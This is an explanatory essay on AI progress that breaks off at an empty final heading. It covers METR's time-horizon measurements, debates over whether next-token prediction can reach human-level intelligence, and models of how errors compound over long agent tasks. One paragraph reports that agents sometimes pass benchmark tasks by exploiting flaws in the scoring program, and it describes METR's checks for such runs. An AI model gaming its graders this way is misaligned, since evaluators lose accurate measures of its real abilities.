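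On this account, f falls because training covers more of the subtasks that come up. Error rates in machine learning often follow a power law in the amount of data, so f would be proportional to D⁻ᵏ, where D is the amount of relevant data and k is a constant. AI companies have increased their data roughly exponentially, which under this power law would make horizons grow exponentially too.

This is a conjecture, partly because relevant data is hard to measure, but it implies that if data growth slowed, models could stay on the same curve with respect to data and still improve more slowly from year to year. Suppose, for illustration, that tenfold growth in data each year has produced three doublings of the horizon each year. Then k is about 0.9. If data grew only fourfold a year, the horizon would double every six and a half months instead of every four.

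Under this explanation, METR's trend also resembles Karpathy's march of nines. Cutting f tenfold adds one nine to each subtask's reliability and makes the horizon ten times as long, which takes 3.3 doublings. By that conversion, models gained about two nines per subtask between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and about two and a half between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview. Karpathy's rule that every nine takes the same amount of work is compatible with a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart, so people who accept both can still disagree about how many nines expert code needs.

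Kwa and colleagues also read 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model, to see why agents fail. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failed attempts, and o1 did so in two. An agent that recovers from its mistakes can get through a longer chain of steps, which fits the idea that greater reliability lengthened the horizon. But o1 gave up too early in 16 attempts, compared with eight for GPT-4. The tasks o1 failed were harder, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

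AI may also be speeding up its own development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, after an investigation, attributed most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's models to help from AI. If that help keeps growing, horizons could grow faster than exponentially.

For models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the growth in task length much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would eventually rise even faster. It rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no slowdown. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, and METR notes that small differences in the data can then lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Past growth is therefore good evidence against a plateau at task lengths models have already passed, but much weaker evidence against one at longer lengths.

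### Long tasks and cheating

The measurements are least certain at the lengths that matter most for expert work. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite, METR had human timings for only five and used estimates for the others. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to half, METR also needs tasks that the model fails, and few of these remained for the best models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", and Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. The longer tasks that METR added in November partly address this problem.

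Cheating makes the estimates even less certain. An agent can sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, the horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings, which is more than half the distance from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview.

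### Clean tasks and real work

Critics object more to the kind of tasks than to their number. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the sample of people used to time the tasks is small and biased, and the tasks are unrealistic. For example, a program can score every task, and none involves working with or against other people. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that a software engineer may oversee projects that last months or years, and that success half the time is a low bar.

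METR accepts much of the criticism of its tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as novelty or an environment that changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messy tasks than on clean ones of the same length. But their scores improved at a similar pace on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This supports the same-trend view, although even the messier tasks were scored automatically.

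Familiarity with the code also greatly affects how long a task takes. In a small experiment on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as the people who maintained it. The agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. By that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 16 hours might take an experienced maintainer between one and three. If the gap stays constant, it delays expert-level code but doesn't change the trend. A factor of 18 is 4.2 doublings, a delay of about a year and a half at the pace since GPT-4. If the gap widens, the benchmark is a poor guide to real work.

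OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's logistic formula to these four percentages, with task lengths of three and six hours, gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. This horizon is far shorter than the one on METR's benchmark, but it doubled every five months, which is nearly the same pace.

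Yet Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds the gap widening at the same company. He estimates that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools, and nine minutes long at Google. The rough fit above also shows little growth at 80%, from about 13 to 17 minutes. Agents may have become much better at sometimes finishing long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The four percentages behind the fit are too few to establish this, particularly since the fit extends to task lengths they don't cover and researchers may have changed what they gave the agents. If it is right, the horizon on real work is well below METR's trend at 80% reliability, though on the trend at a lower level of reliability.

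Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, so task length alone does not predict how an agent will do, even within one company. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

The same-trend view has the least support on tasks that require judgement. METR's November suite included some of these tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard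 for its employees.

Neither result is specific to code, and a single round of testing cannot show whether models are improving. A repeat in a year or two would be more informative. If models can by then design useful tests and finish longer programming tasks, their judgement probably improves as their time horizons grow. If their time horizons have doubled several more times but the tests they design are still useless, expert work must require something that METR's main curve does not measure.

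## Whether predicting the next token can lead to human-level intelligence

METR's time horizons don't show whether next-token prediction alone can lead to human-level intelligence, because the systems METR measures have also had other training. The arguments about prediction start from the training task itself, and the most informative experiments use models trained only to predict the next token.

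### No goals and no experience

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, won the 2024 Turing Award. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview Patel published in September 2025, he argued that language models learn from the wrong material. A reinforcement learner learns from the results of its own actions, whereas a language model learns to imitate what people did in the situations it is shown.

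Sutton follows the computer scientist John McCarthy, who defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggested that a language model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this doesn't count, because predicting tokens does not influence them. Without a goal, he said, there is no right thing to say, so the model has nothing to check its knowledge against. A reply in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues that the goals in McCarthy's definition can be someone else's, since an intelligent servant is conceivable. On that reading, the goal could come from a programmer who asks for a bug fix, with tests as the standard. But both come from outside the prediction training, so the reply leaves much of Sutton's objection unanswered.

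He also objected that a language model doesn't learn from what happens to it. If a conversation takes an unexpected turn, the model makes no lasting adjustment. Patel pointed out that models do adjust while they work, for example when they notice halfway through a maths problem that their approach is wrong and start again. Both are right, but about different timescales. A coding agent that reads an error message and tries another fix has responded to experience, but its parameters haven't changed, so it may repeat the mistake next week. A company could, however, keep training a model to predict the records of its own sessions, which include the results of its actions. The objection therefore applies to models whose parameters stay fixed after training, not to prediction itself.

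Sutton's more fundamental claim concerns world models. He argued that language models can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen. This is too strong, because a lot of text records what happened. When a web page shows a Python session in which someone typed `7 * 8`, the next token, `56`, is the computer's output, not a person's opinion. Error messages and laboratory results also record what happened. The claim is more convincing about the consequences of a model's own actions, because those actions don't change its pretraining text. Records can also mislead a reader who cannot experiment. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, the records may link it with death even though it helps.

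Patel proposed a compromise in which prediction gives the model reasonable first attempts and experience then improves them. Sutton disagreed, citing a pattern from his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, in which methods built on human knowledge do well at first but eventually lose to methods that rely on computation and experience. He conceded that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, and that he was speculating when he said researchers become psychologically locked into it. His objection is thus a forecast based on the history of the field, and he does not identify anything that would make the combination fail.

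The two men also disagreed about what human intelligence consists of. Sutton thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding people, with language "a small veneer on the surface". Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and process it safely, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton accepted this account but considered imitation a small addition to trial and error. Imitation matters a great deal if AGI means doing nearly all intellectual work, because people learn law, mathematics and programming largely from other people. Sutton's emphasis on trial and error makes more sense if AGI means coping with an unfamiliar environment as an animal does.

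### A model of text or a model of the world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks that recognise images, said in May 2025 that "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models) would not produce human-level AI (Language Log, *AMI not AGI?*). In an April 2026 lecture, he called the industry's expectation that LLMs will get there "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). LeCun has a stake in the answer, since he left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, which had recently raised over $1 billion.

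LeCun argues that planning requires a model that predicts what the world will be like after an action, so that a system can compare possible actions before taking one. He thinks such a system has to learn from images, video, audio and scientific measurements, which are noisy and continuous, unlike the discrete tokens of text. At the RAISE Summit in 2026, he granted that language models can pass the bar exam and write code, but said they were "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video or industrial sensor readings. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he said this is why there are no domestic robots or fully self-driving cars.

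He disagrees with the companies he criticises about what a system should predict and from which data, but he does not object to prediction in general. Language Log describes his alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture, as a form of self-supervised learning, in which the training data supplies the right answers, as it does for next-token prediction.

LeCun's argument is weakest for code. Programs, error messages and test results are all text, so a coding agent can observe most of the consequences of its actions in the medium it was trained on. LeCun told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that there is a market for language models but that they will not lead to human-level intelligence or anything similar. His standard for human-level intelligence includes practical abilities that a 10-year-old has and machines still lack. A system might fail that standard and still do nearly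 all intellectual work, depending on how much of that work draws on an understanding of physical things.

### A path that models fail to find

Sutton and LeCun base their arguments mainly on what text leaves out. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) used a simple puzzle to show that prediction can also fail when the text contains everything the model needs.

Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguished training from generation. In training, the model always sees the correct preceding tokens, even if it would have written different ones, which is called teacher forcing. In generation, the model continues from its own output. LeCun's warning that small errors compound over a long answer is about generation, and it assumes that training has already produced an accurate predictor. Bachmann and Nagarajan asked whether training always does.

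In their puzzle, several paths lead away from a central starting point, like the rays of a star. Every point has a number. The model receives the links in random order, then the start and the goal, and has to write out the path between them. With two paths, the links might be:

40→88, 7→63, 21→40, 15→32, 7→21, 63→15

If the start is 7 and the goal is 88, the answer is 7, 21, 40, 88. It is easy to find by working backwards, because only 40 leads to 88, only 21 leads to 40, and only 7 leads to 21.

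Under teacher forcing, the model learns to predict each number from the links and the correct numbers before it. To predict 40 after 7 and 21, it only needs to find the link that begins with 21. The same trick gives 88, and the model doesn't have to know where the path is going. The only number it can't get this way is 21, because two links begin with 7, and choosing between them requires following the path back from the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the trick the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

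The shortcut also makes the proper method harder to learn. Once the model can predict the later numbers easily, predicting them no longer teaches it to work backwards, so it has to learn the whole method from the first choice alone. It gets no partial credit for learning some of the steps. If the method has l steps, with |C| possible operations at each, the model may have to search |C|ˡ combinations. With ten possible operations at each of five steps, that is 100,000 combinations. With separate feedback on each step, it would have to try at most 50 operations.

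Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small GPT model from scratch, a large pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. They trained each model on up to 200,000 puzzles of one shape until it answered all of them correctly. On new puzzles of the same shape, accuracy was only about the same as from choosing a path at random and following it to the end, which is 50% for two paths and 20% for five.

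To confirm the cause, they gave the models a random first step. In nearly all cases the models followed the path it began to the end, whether or not it led to the goal. The exceptions were stars with many paths, where training was difficult. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) notes that when a model generates text, a mistake at the choice the model never learned can set off a cascade of errors. In the puzzle, each later step is correct given the one before, but the whole answer is wrong.

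Two changes to the training helped. In one, the models learned to write the path backwards, from the goal to the start. Each number then followed directly from the one before, and even the models trained from scratch solved the puzzle. In the other, the researchers replaced the correct earlier numbers in the input with an uninformative placeholder, which made the shortcut impossible. In most cases the task was then too hard for the models to fit even the training puzzles. But on some of the easier stars they learned to solve new puzzles, and their accuracy rose first on the later numbers, which suggests they had learned to work backwards. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that this method did not work consistently.

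These results show that the failure came from the training task, not the models' architecture, since the same architectures could solve the puzzle when they wrote the solution in reverse. We can expect the same problem when an early part of a text depends on a later part and the text doesn't include the reasoning that connects them. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest novels as an example, since an author may have to decide on a backstory before writing the conflict that precedes it in the book, but they did not test this. Code may have the same kind of dependency. A programmer might choose a data structure in the first lines of a file because of a requirement that appears several hundred lines later.

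An agent that can check its answer can also keep guessing until it is right. If each attempt at a five-path puzzle succeeds one time in five, the agent will need about five attempts on average. But if it has to make five such choices in a row, with no feedback until the end, it will need about 3,125.

### When predicting is harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about superhuman AI, argues that a system trained on human text can become more capable than the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Many people think such a system can at best match the writers.

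He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the line "8,633, 89, 97" only had to pick two primes and multiply them. A model that has read "8,633" has to find the factors to predict what comes next. This takes a little work for small numbers, but if each prime has 300 digits, no publicly known method can do it in a reasonable time. A perfect predictor would therefore need abilities that the page's writer lacked.

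More ordinary texts have the same property. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of a case history in which a bat farmer arrives with a cough and then develops a fever. The doctor only had to write down what happened, but a model would need something like a theory of the disease to predict it reliably. To predict which mistake a person will make, it also helps to know both the right answer and how that person tends to go wrong. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who can reproduce someone's errors without being equally prone to them.

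This disproves the claim that the training task rewards ability only up to human level, but it does not show that any model will exceed that level, because a task can reward an ability that the model never learns. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models will obviously not factor large numbers.

With limited parameters and computing time, training will tend to favour broad improvements over a rare and difficult skill, because the rare skill barely affects the average loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one token in a million belongs to a list of a number's factors, and that the model's loss on those tokens is 7, against an average of 2 on all text. Learning to factor perfectly would lower the average loss by 0.000007. Reducing the loss on everything else by 0.1% would lower the average by about 0.002, nearly 300 times as much. A model also does a fixed amount of calculation for each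 token, so it cannot work through a long problem before it answers unless it writes out the steps.

The star puzzle shows a further limit. The models learned the shortcut even though every puzzle required the difficult skill and that skill was well within their ability.

### Better than people at the training task

Language models surpassed humans at next-token prediction years ago without reaching human-level intelligence, so human-level prediction isn't enough for it. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people guessed passages from web pages one token at a time, seeing the right answer after each guess. They were right 29% of the time on average, over 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same material, and even a model with 125 million parameters, about a thousandth of GPT-3's size, beat every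 participant.

Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. The gap between people and models shrank considerably on tokens that were whole words, so unfamiliarity with tokens may have lowered people's scores. But counting only whole words also removed many rare names, which models know better than people do.

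Training rewards a model for assigning good probabilities to every possible next token, and the best single guess is only part of that task. People cannot assign probabilities to 50,000 tokens, so the researchers showed 54 participants passages, each with two possible next tokens, one real and one produced by a small version of GPT-2, and asked how likely each token was to be the real one. They used the 1,640 answers to estimate the participants' perplexity, which converts the loss into an effective number of equally likely choices. The participants did worse than the small GPT-2. This result is less certain, because some participants found the scoring hard to understand, and people are generally poor at stating probabilities accurately.

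GPT-3 was almost twice as good as people at guessing the next token, but it was clearly less intelligent than they were and solved none of the HumanEval programming problems. Shlegeris and colleagues explain how a model can be better at prediction without being more intelligent. A predictor has to estimate how likely every continuation is, while someone writing a text needs only one sensible continuation. The predictor can improve by learning how often certain names occur or how particular websites format their pages, neither of which makes it better at reasoning.

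Language models are already better than people at predicting the next token, the task the models were trained on. This weakens arguments on both sides. People who think imitation stops at human level have to explain this result, and people who expect prediction to lead to intelligence have to say how much further the loss must fall first, since the comparison with people doesn't show that.

### What the training builds

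You can't tell from a lower loss how a model achieved it. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that calling a model "just a next-token predictor" confuses the process that shaped it with the way it works.

Alexander compares training by prediction to evolution. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but a person doing arithmetic isn't thinking about either. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain itself learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting its connections when it is wrong. A child may learn addition partly by predicting what a teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child still learns real addition. In the same way, Alexander says, training by prediction can give a language model general methods and a model of the world.

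He gives an example from research at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts line breaks. Claude has to count the characters in the current line and compare the count with the line's expected length. Using a separate internal feature for each position would be simple but wasteful, since a line of 100 characters would need 100 features, while a single feature that increased with each character would be too imprecise. Claude instead represents the count as a position on a helix in six dimensions and compares quantities by rotating such curves. Nobody designed this method, and it is a calculation rather than a guess based on which tokens tend to appear together.

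This is a good answer to the claim that a predictor can contain only word statistics, but it is weaker support for the claim that prediction will build whatever intelligence requires. Training on prediction produced a working method for counting characters, but in the star puzzle it produced a shortcut that failed. Knowing that a model was trained to predict the next token doesn't tell us which to expect, so researchers have to examine each ability separately.

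The comparison with the brain is also incomplete. People sense the results of their own actions, so learning to predict what they will sense includes learning what their actions do. The text a model is pretrained on doesn't depend on anything the model does. Alexander accepts that models and people may differ in important ways because they learned to predict different things, which is close to Sutton and LeCun's view.

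### Outplaying the players in the data

In March 2023 Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, whether next-token prediction could surpass human performance. Sutskever thought it could. He argued that to predict what people write, a model has to learn what produces their behaviour, including their thoughts, feelings and ideas. One could then ask the model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Even if no such person exists, he said, the model might extrapolate from ordinary people, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

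Chess can test part of this question because ratings measure skill. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next character in written records of games from the website Lichess. The models had 50 million parameters and were never shown the board or the rules. One learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

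The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The first was almost 500 points above the best players in its data, and by the usual rating formula, a player with that lead would score well over 90% against them. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

The improvement depended on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most likely token. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as the players in its training data did. Near 0, it almost always plays the most likely move. Suppose players find the best move in a position 60% of the time and otherwise make various mistakes. The model also plays the best move 60% of the time at temperature 1, but almost always plays it near 0. In effect, it takes a majority vote among the players, which filters out their individual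 mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a perfect imitator at temperature 1 cannot outperform the best of its teachers. If k experts with behaviours f₁ to fₖ contribute equally in every situation, the model learns their average, f̄, and its expected reward R is

R(f̄) = (1/k) · Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

A model that samples its answers in the same proportions as the experts it learned from will score their average, which can't exceed the best expert's score. At a low temperature this limit no longer applies, and the model can also combine the knowledge of specialists. For example, one expert might know databases and another graphics, with each always answering correctly in their own field and picking at random among ten options in the other. On an even mix of questions, each expert scores 55%. A model that learned equally from both gives the right answer a 55% probability in either field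 and each wrong answer 5%, so at a temperature near 0 it answers everything correctly. A system could become competent in more fields than any human this way without producing any new ideas.

A vote does not remove mistakes that most people share. If 60% of players fall into the same trap, a model at low temperature falls into it every time. The researchers think this is why the third model did not improve. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. The data fit this explanation, since stronger players varied less in the moves they chose. However, the researchers could measure this only in positions that occurred often, which excludes most of the middle game.

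They also warn that their results are not evidence of new solutions or new abstract reasoning. Lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that Stockfish considered best from 22.6% to 29.6%, and most of the benefit came from a small number of positions where the model avoided blunders. The experiment didn't test Sutskever's more ambitious case, a person with more insight than anyone in the data.

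By the same reasoning, a model that learns from one programmer who forgets to close a file and another who gets a loop boundary wrong can avoid both errors. But if most public code neglects some aspect of security or long-term design, a majority vote will reproduce that neglect. Asking for code by an expert may help, because the model can then give more weight to the better programmers in its data, but it would have to extrapolate to surpass them.

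Sutskever has since become less confident about how well models do that. In an interview that Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* in November 2025, he said that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less, he said, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes that models make. He described a model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then brings back the first when it fixes the second. He no longer believed that a hundred times the scale would transform everything. This is consistent with his earlier answer, since he said in 2023 that the existing approach was probably not quite the form AGI would take. But extrapolating to a wiser person is a demanding kind of generalization, so if he is right that models generalize poorly, his original argument is much weaker.

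### From theory to experiment

Writing one token at a time does not in itself limit what a system can produce. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of any text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, just as it was for the line `return a + b`. A predictor with the right probabilities could therefore write anything an expert programmer could. The rule does not show whether training can find those probabilities, or how much data and computing power that would take.

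Bachmann and Nagarajan also cite theoretical work on this second problem. Some tasks with many steps are practically impossible to learn from the final answers alone, but a next-token predictor can learn them if the text spells out each step before the answer. What a model can learn from prediction therefore depends partly on how much of people's reasoning is in the text. Mathematicians usually publish proofs without their failed attempts, and programmers publish finished code much more often than the discussions that led to it. Companies can commission or generate the missing steps, but a person or program must then check whether they are right.

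Experiments could test how far this goes. Researchers could repeat the chess study with much larger models and look for strong moves that players in the data almost never make, since a majority vote could not explain those. For text, they could train a model only on documents from before a certain date and test it on problems that people later solved with a new idea. They would have to test the model before it received any other training and check carefully that the solutions were not in its data.

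To test Sutton's objection, researchers could give two copies of a model the same job for several months and let only one update its parameters from the results. If the copy with fixed parameters and good written notes kept up, learning on the job would matter less than he thinks. To test LeCun's, they could train one system on text and another on video with similar amounts of computing power, then have both plan the same physical tasks from descriptions and from camera images. If the text-trained system failed only with the images, it would lack perception. If it also failed with complete descriptions, that would support his claim that text does not teach a model enough about the world to plan in it.

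## How errors add up over a long task

A system may be able to do every step of a long task and still fail to finish it, because each step is another chance to go wrong. LeCun made this into one of the best-known arguments against language models. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes the slides he used at New York University in 2023. He assumed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that errors are independent. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

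P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

However small e is, this gets closer to zero as the answer gets longer.

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable per step completes 100 steps 37% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable completes them 90% of the time. The proposed explanation of METR's trend applies this formula to the subtasks of a project.

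### How long a nine takes

LeCun used the formula to argue that long answers go wrong. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used it to argue that progress is faster than it looks. They turned it round to find the number of steps H at which success falls to a chosen level s:

H = ln s / ln p

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing the whole task falls to 50% after 69 steps. At 99.9%, it takes 693 steps to fall that far. A gain of 0.9 percentage points per step therefore makes the feasible task ten times as long, but someone who tests models only on single steps would barely notice the difference. Each doubling of the task's length requires a smaller gain in accuracy. For a 50% chance of success, a model needs to get each step right 95.8% of the time on a 16-step task, 97.9% on 32 steps, 98.9% on 64 and 99.5% on 128.

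The formula therefore doesn't settle whether models will plateau. They would plateau if something kept their failure rate per step from falling below a floor. With a floor of one failure in 1,000 steps, the longest task they could complete half the time would stay at 693 steps, however much companies spent. Without a floor, progress depends on how long each extra nine of reliability takes. If every nine takes the same amount of work, as Karpathy's rule says, and companies do that work at a steady pace, horizons grow exponentially, as in METR's trend. Each nine makes the horizon ten times longer, which is about 3.3 doublings, so a nine takes about 13 months if horizons double every four months and about 23 months if they double every seven.

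### Mistakes that an agent can undo

LeCun's formula assumes that every error is fatal and independent of the others. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption. The assumption that errors are fatal is at least as doubtful. A reply in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model that reasons in writing can write down a wrong estimate, notice the mistake and correct it. The chance of a wrong answer then falls again, whereas under the formula it can only rise.

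Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether it describes systems in actual use, where a verifier often checks the model's output. For a coding agent, the verifier may be a set of tests. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, and the tests catch nine out of ten in time for it to fix them. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, so the chance of completing 100 steps without one rises from 37% to 90%, even though the model itself is no better.

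This reply weakens LeCun's conclusion, but the formula still applies to errors that nobody catches, and a longer task gives those errors more chances to occur. Recovery helps more with some kinds of mistake than others. A crash shows at once that something is wrong, but code can pass every test and still rest on a wrong assumption about what the customer wants, like those Karpathy complained of in early 2026.

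### Half-lives

If agents recovered well from their mistakes, their success rate should fall more slowly on long tasks than the simple formula predicts. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, compared METR's results with that prediction in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of a fatal error in the next stretch of a task, given that none has happened so far. Because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people, a constant hazard rate means that the agent faces the same risk for each minute the task would take a person.

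The agent's chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. That amount is METR's 50% horizon, and it works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Higher success rates require much shorter tasks, and the table shows how much shorter. It also shows how many months agents take to go from completing a task of a given length half the time to completing it more reliably, if all horizons grow at the same rate.

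| Success rate | Horizon, compared with the 50% horizon | Delay if horizons double every 7 months | Delay if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 19 months | 11 months |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 43 months | 24 months |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 66 months | 38 months |

Ord's curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one parameter instead of two, although he had not run a formal statistical comparison. It also roughly predicted the 80% horizon, putting it at 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that the tasks consist of many parts that all have to succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

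People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would complete about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. People may be better at repairing their mistakes. Ord also pointed out that the human figures combine people of different ability, which would flatten the curve even if each person had a constant hazard.

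In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, s sets the scale, and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and a k of 0.6 succeeds at 35% of two-hour tasks, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. But it succeeds at 74% of 15-minute tasks, compared with 84% under a constant hazard.

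Hamilton's estimate of k was significantly below 1 for every model, which persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Most models had a k of about 0.6, and newer models had lower hazards overall but much the same k. People had a k of about 0.37, so a person would do better than an agent with the same 50% horizon on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

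### Lower risk or easier tasks

METR's curves compare different tasks, so they don't show whether an agent's hazard, its risk of failing at each moment, falls as it works on a single task. Success can fall slowly from short tasks to long ones even if the hazard doesn't fall during any of them. If the hazard did fall during a task, an agent that got through the difficult start of a long project would probably finish it.

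Suppose the hazard within each task is constant, but half of all tasks are easy for their length, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent's average success is then 71% on one-hour tasks, 38% on four-hour tasks and 25% on eight-hour tasks. If we fitted a single constant hazard to the one-hour figure, we would expect 25% at four hours and 6% at eight. The hazard seems to fall with task length because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

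Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any within-task k equal to or greater than β, the slope of METR's curve, can produce exactly the same curve, given a suitable mixture of easy and hard tasks. For example, a curve with a β of 0.8 could come from a k of 0.8, 1 or 2, which correspond to a falling, constant or rising hazard. More precise measurements of the same kind would not distinguish between these possibilities.

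Researchers can estimate k by running each task several times and comparing, across task lengths, how often one run succeeds with how often two runs both do. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at an equally demanding two-hour task. If the hazard rises during the task, with a k of 2, the equivalent task takes about an hour and 25 minutes. If it falls, with a k of 0.6, the equivalent task takes about three hours and ten minutes. In general, the equivalent task is 2^(1/k) times as long.

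Zhao applied this method to two public releases of METR's records, with 170 and 228 tasks. In the analyses that Zhao counts as evidence, the 95% interval for 1/k was never entirely above one, so none supported a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the older release, the interval was entirely below one, which points to a rising hazard. GPT-5's estimate was 0.30 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.54). These figures use only pairs of runs from different batches, because runs launched together may fail for the same reason, such as a faulty server.

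The newer release gave a weaker result. Only five of its ten strongest models had enough runs in different batches, and three of those five had intervals below one. When Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed with people, excluding those with estimated times, none of the ten models had an interval below one.

These results depend on several assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. Zhao assumes that runs of the same task in different batches are independent once we know how hard the task is, that difficulty varies as much among long tasks of a given length as among short ones, and that the type of curve METR uses correctly describes average success. To draw conclusions about what happens during a task, Zhao must also assume that a two-hour task is like the first two hours of a longer one, but METR never observed the same task at two lengths. Without that assumption, the result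 could simply mean that, from shorter tasks to longer ones, difficulty for agents increases faster than the time people need. Zhao is the sole author and credits AI assistants with much of the mathematics and code, but reports having personally checked the proofs and results.

This criticism doesn't affect Ord's revised predictions, because they concern average success at each task length, which the curves show. But it removes the support for the claim that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task.

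GPT-5 always solved some two-hour tasks and never solved others, and repeated runs also show how common this pattern is. Zhao cites a count that grouped METR's runs by model and task, in which 83% of the groups were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A firm that learned to tell which tasks an agent can do could give it only those and get much better reliability than the average suggests. Retrying the other tasks would help less than the simple formula implies.

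### What 99% reliability requires

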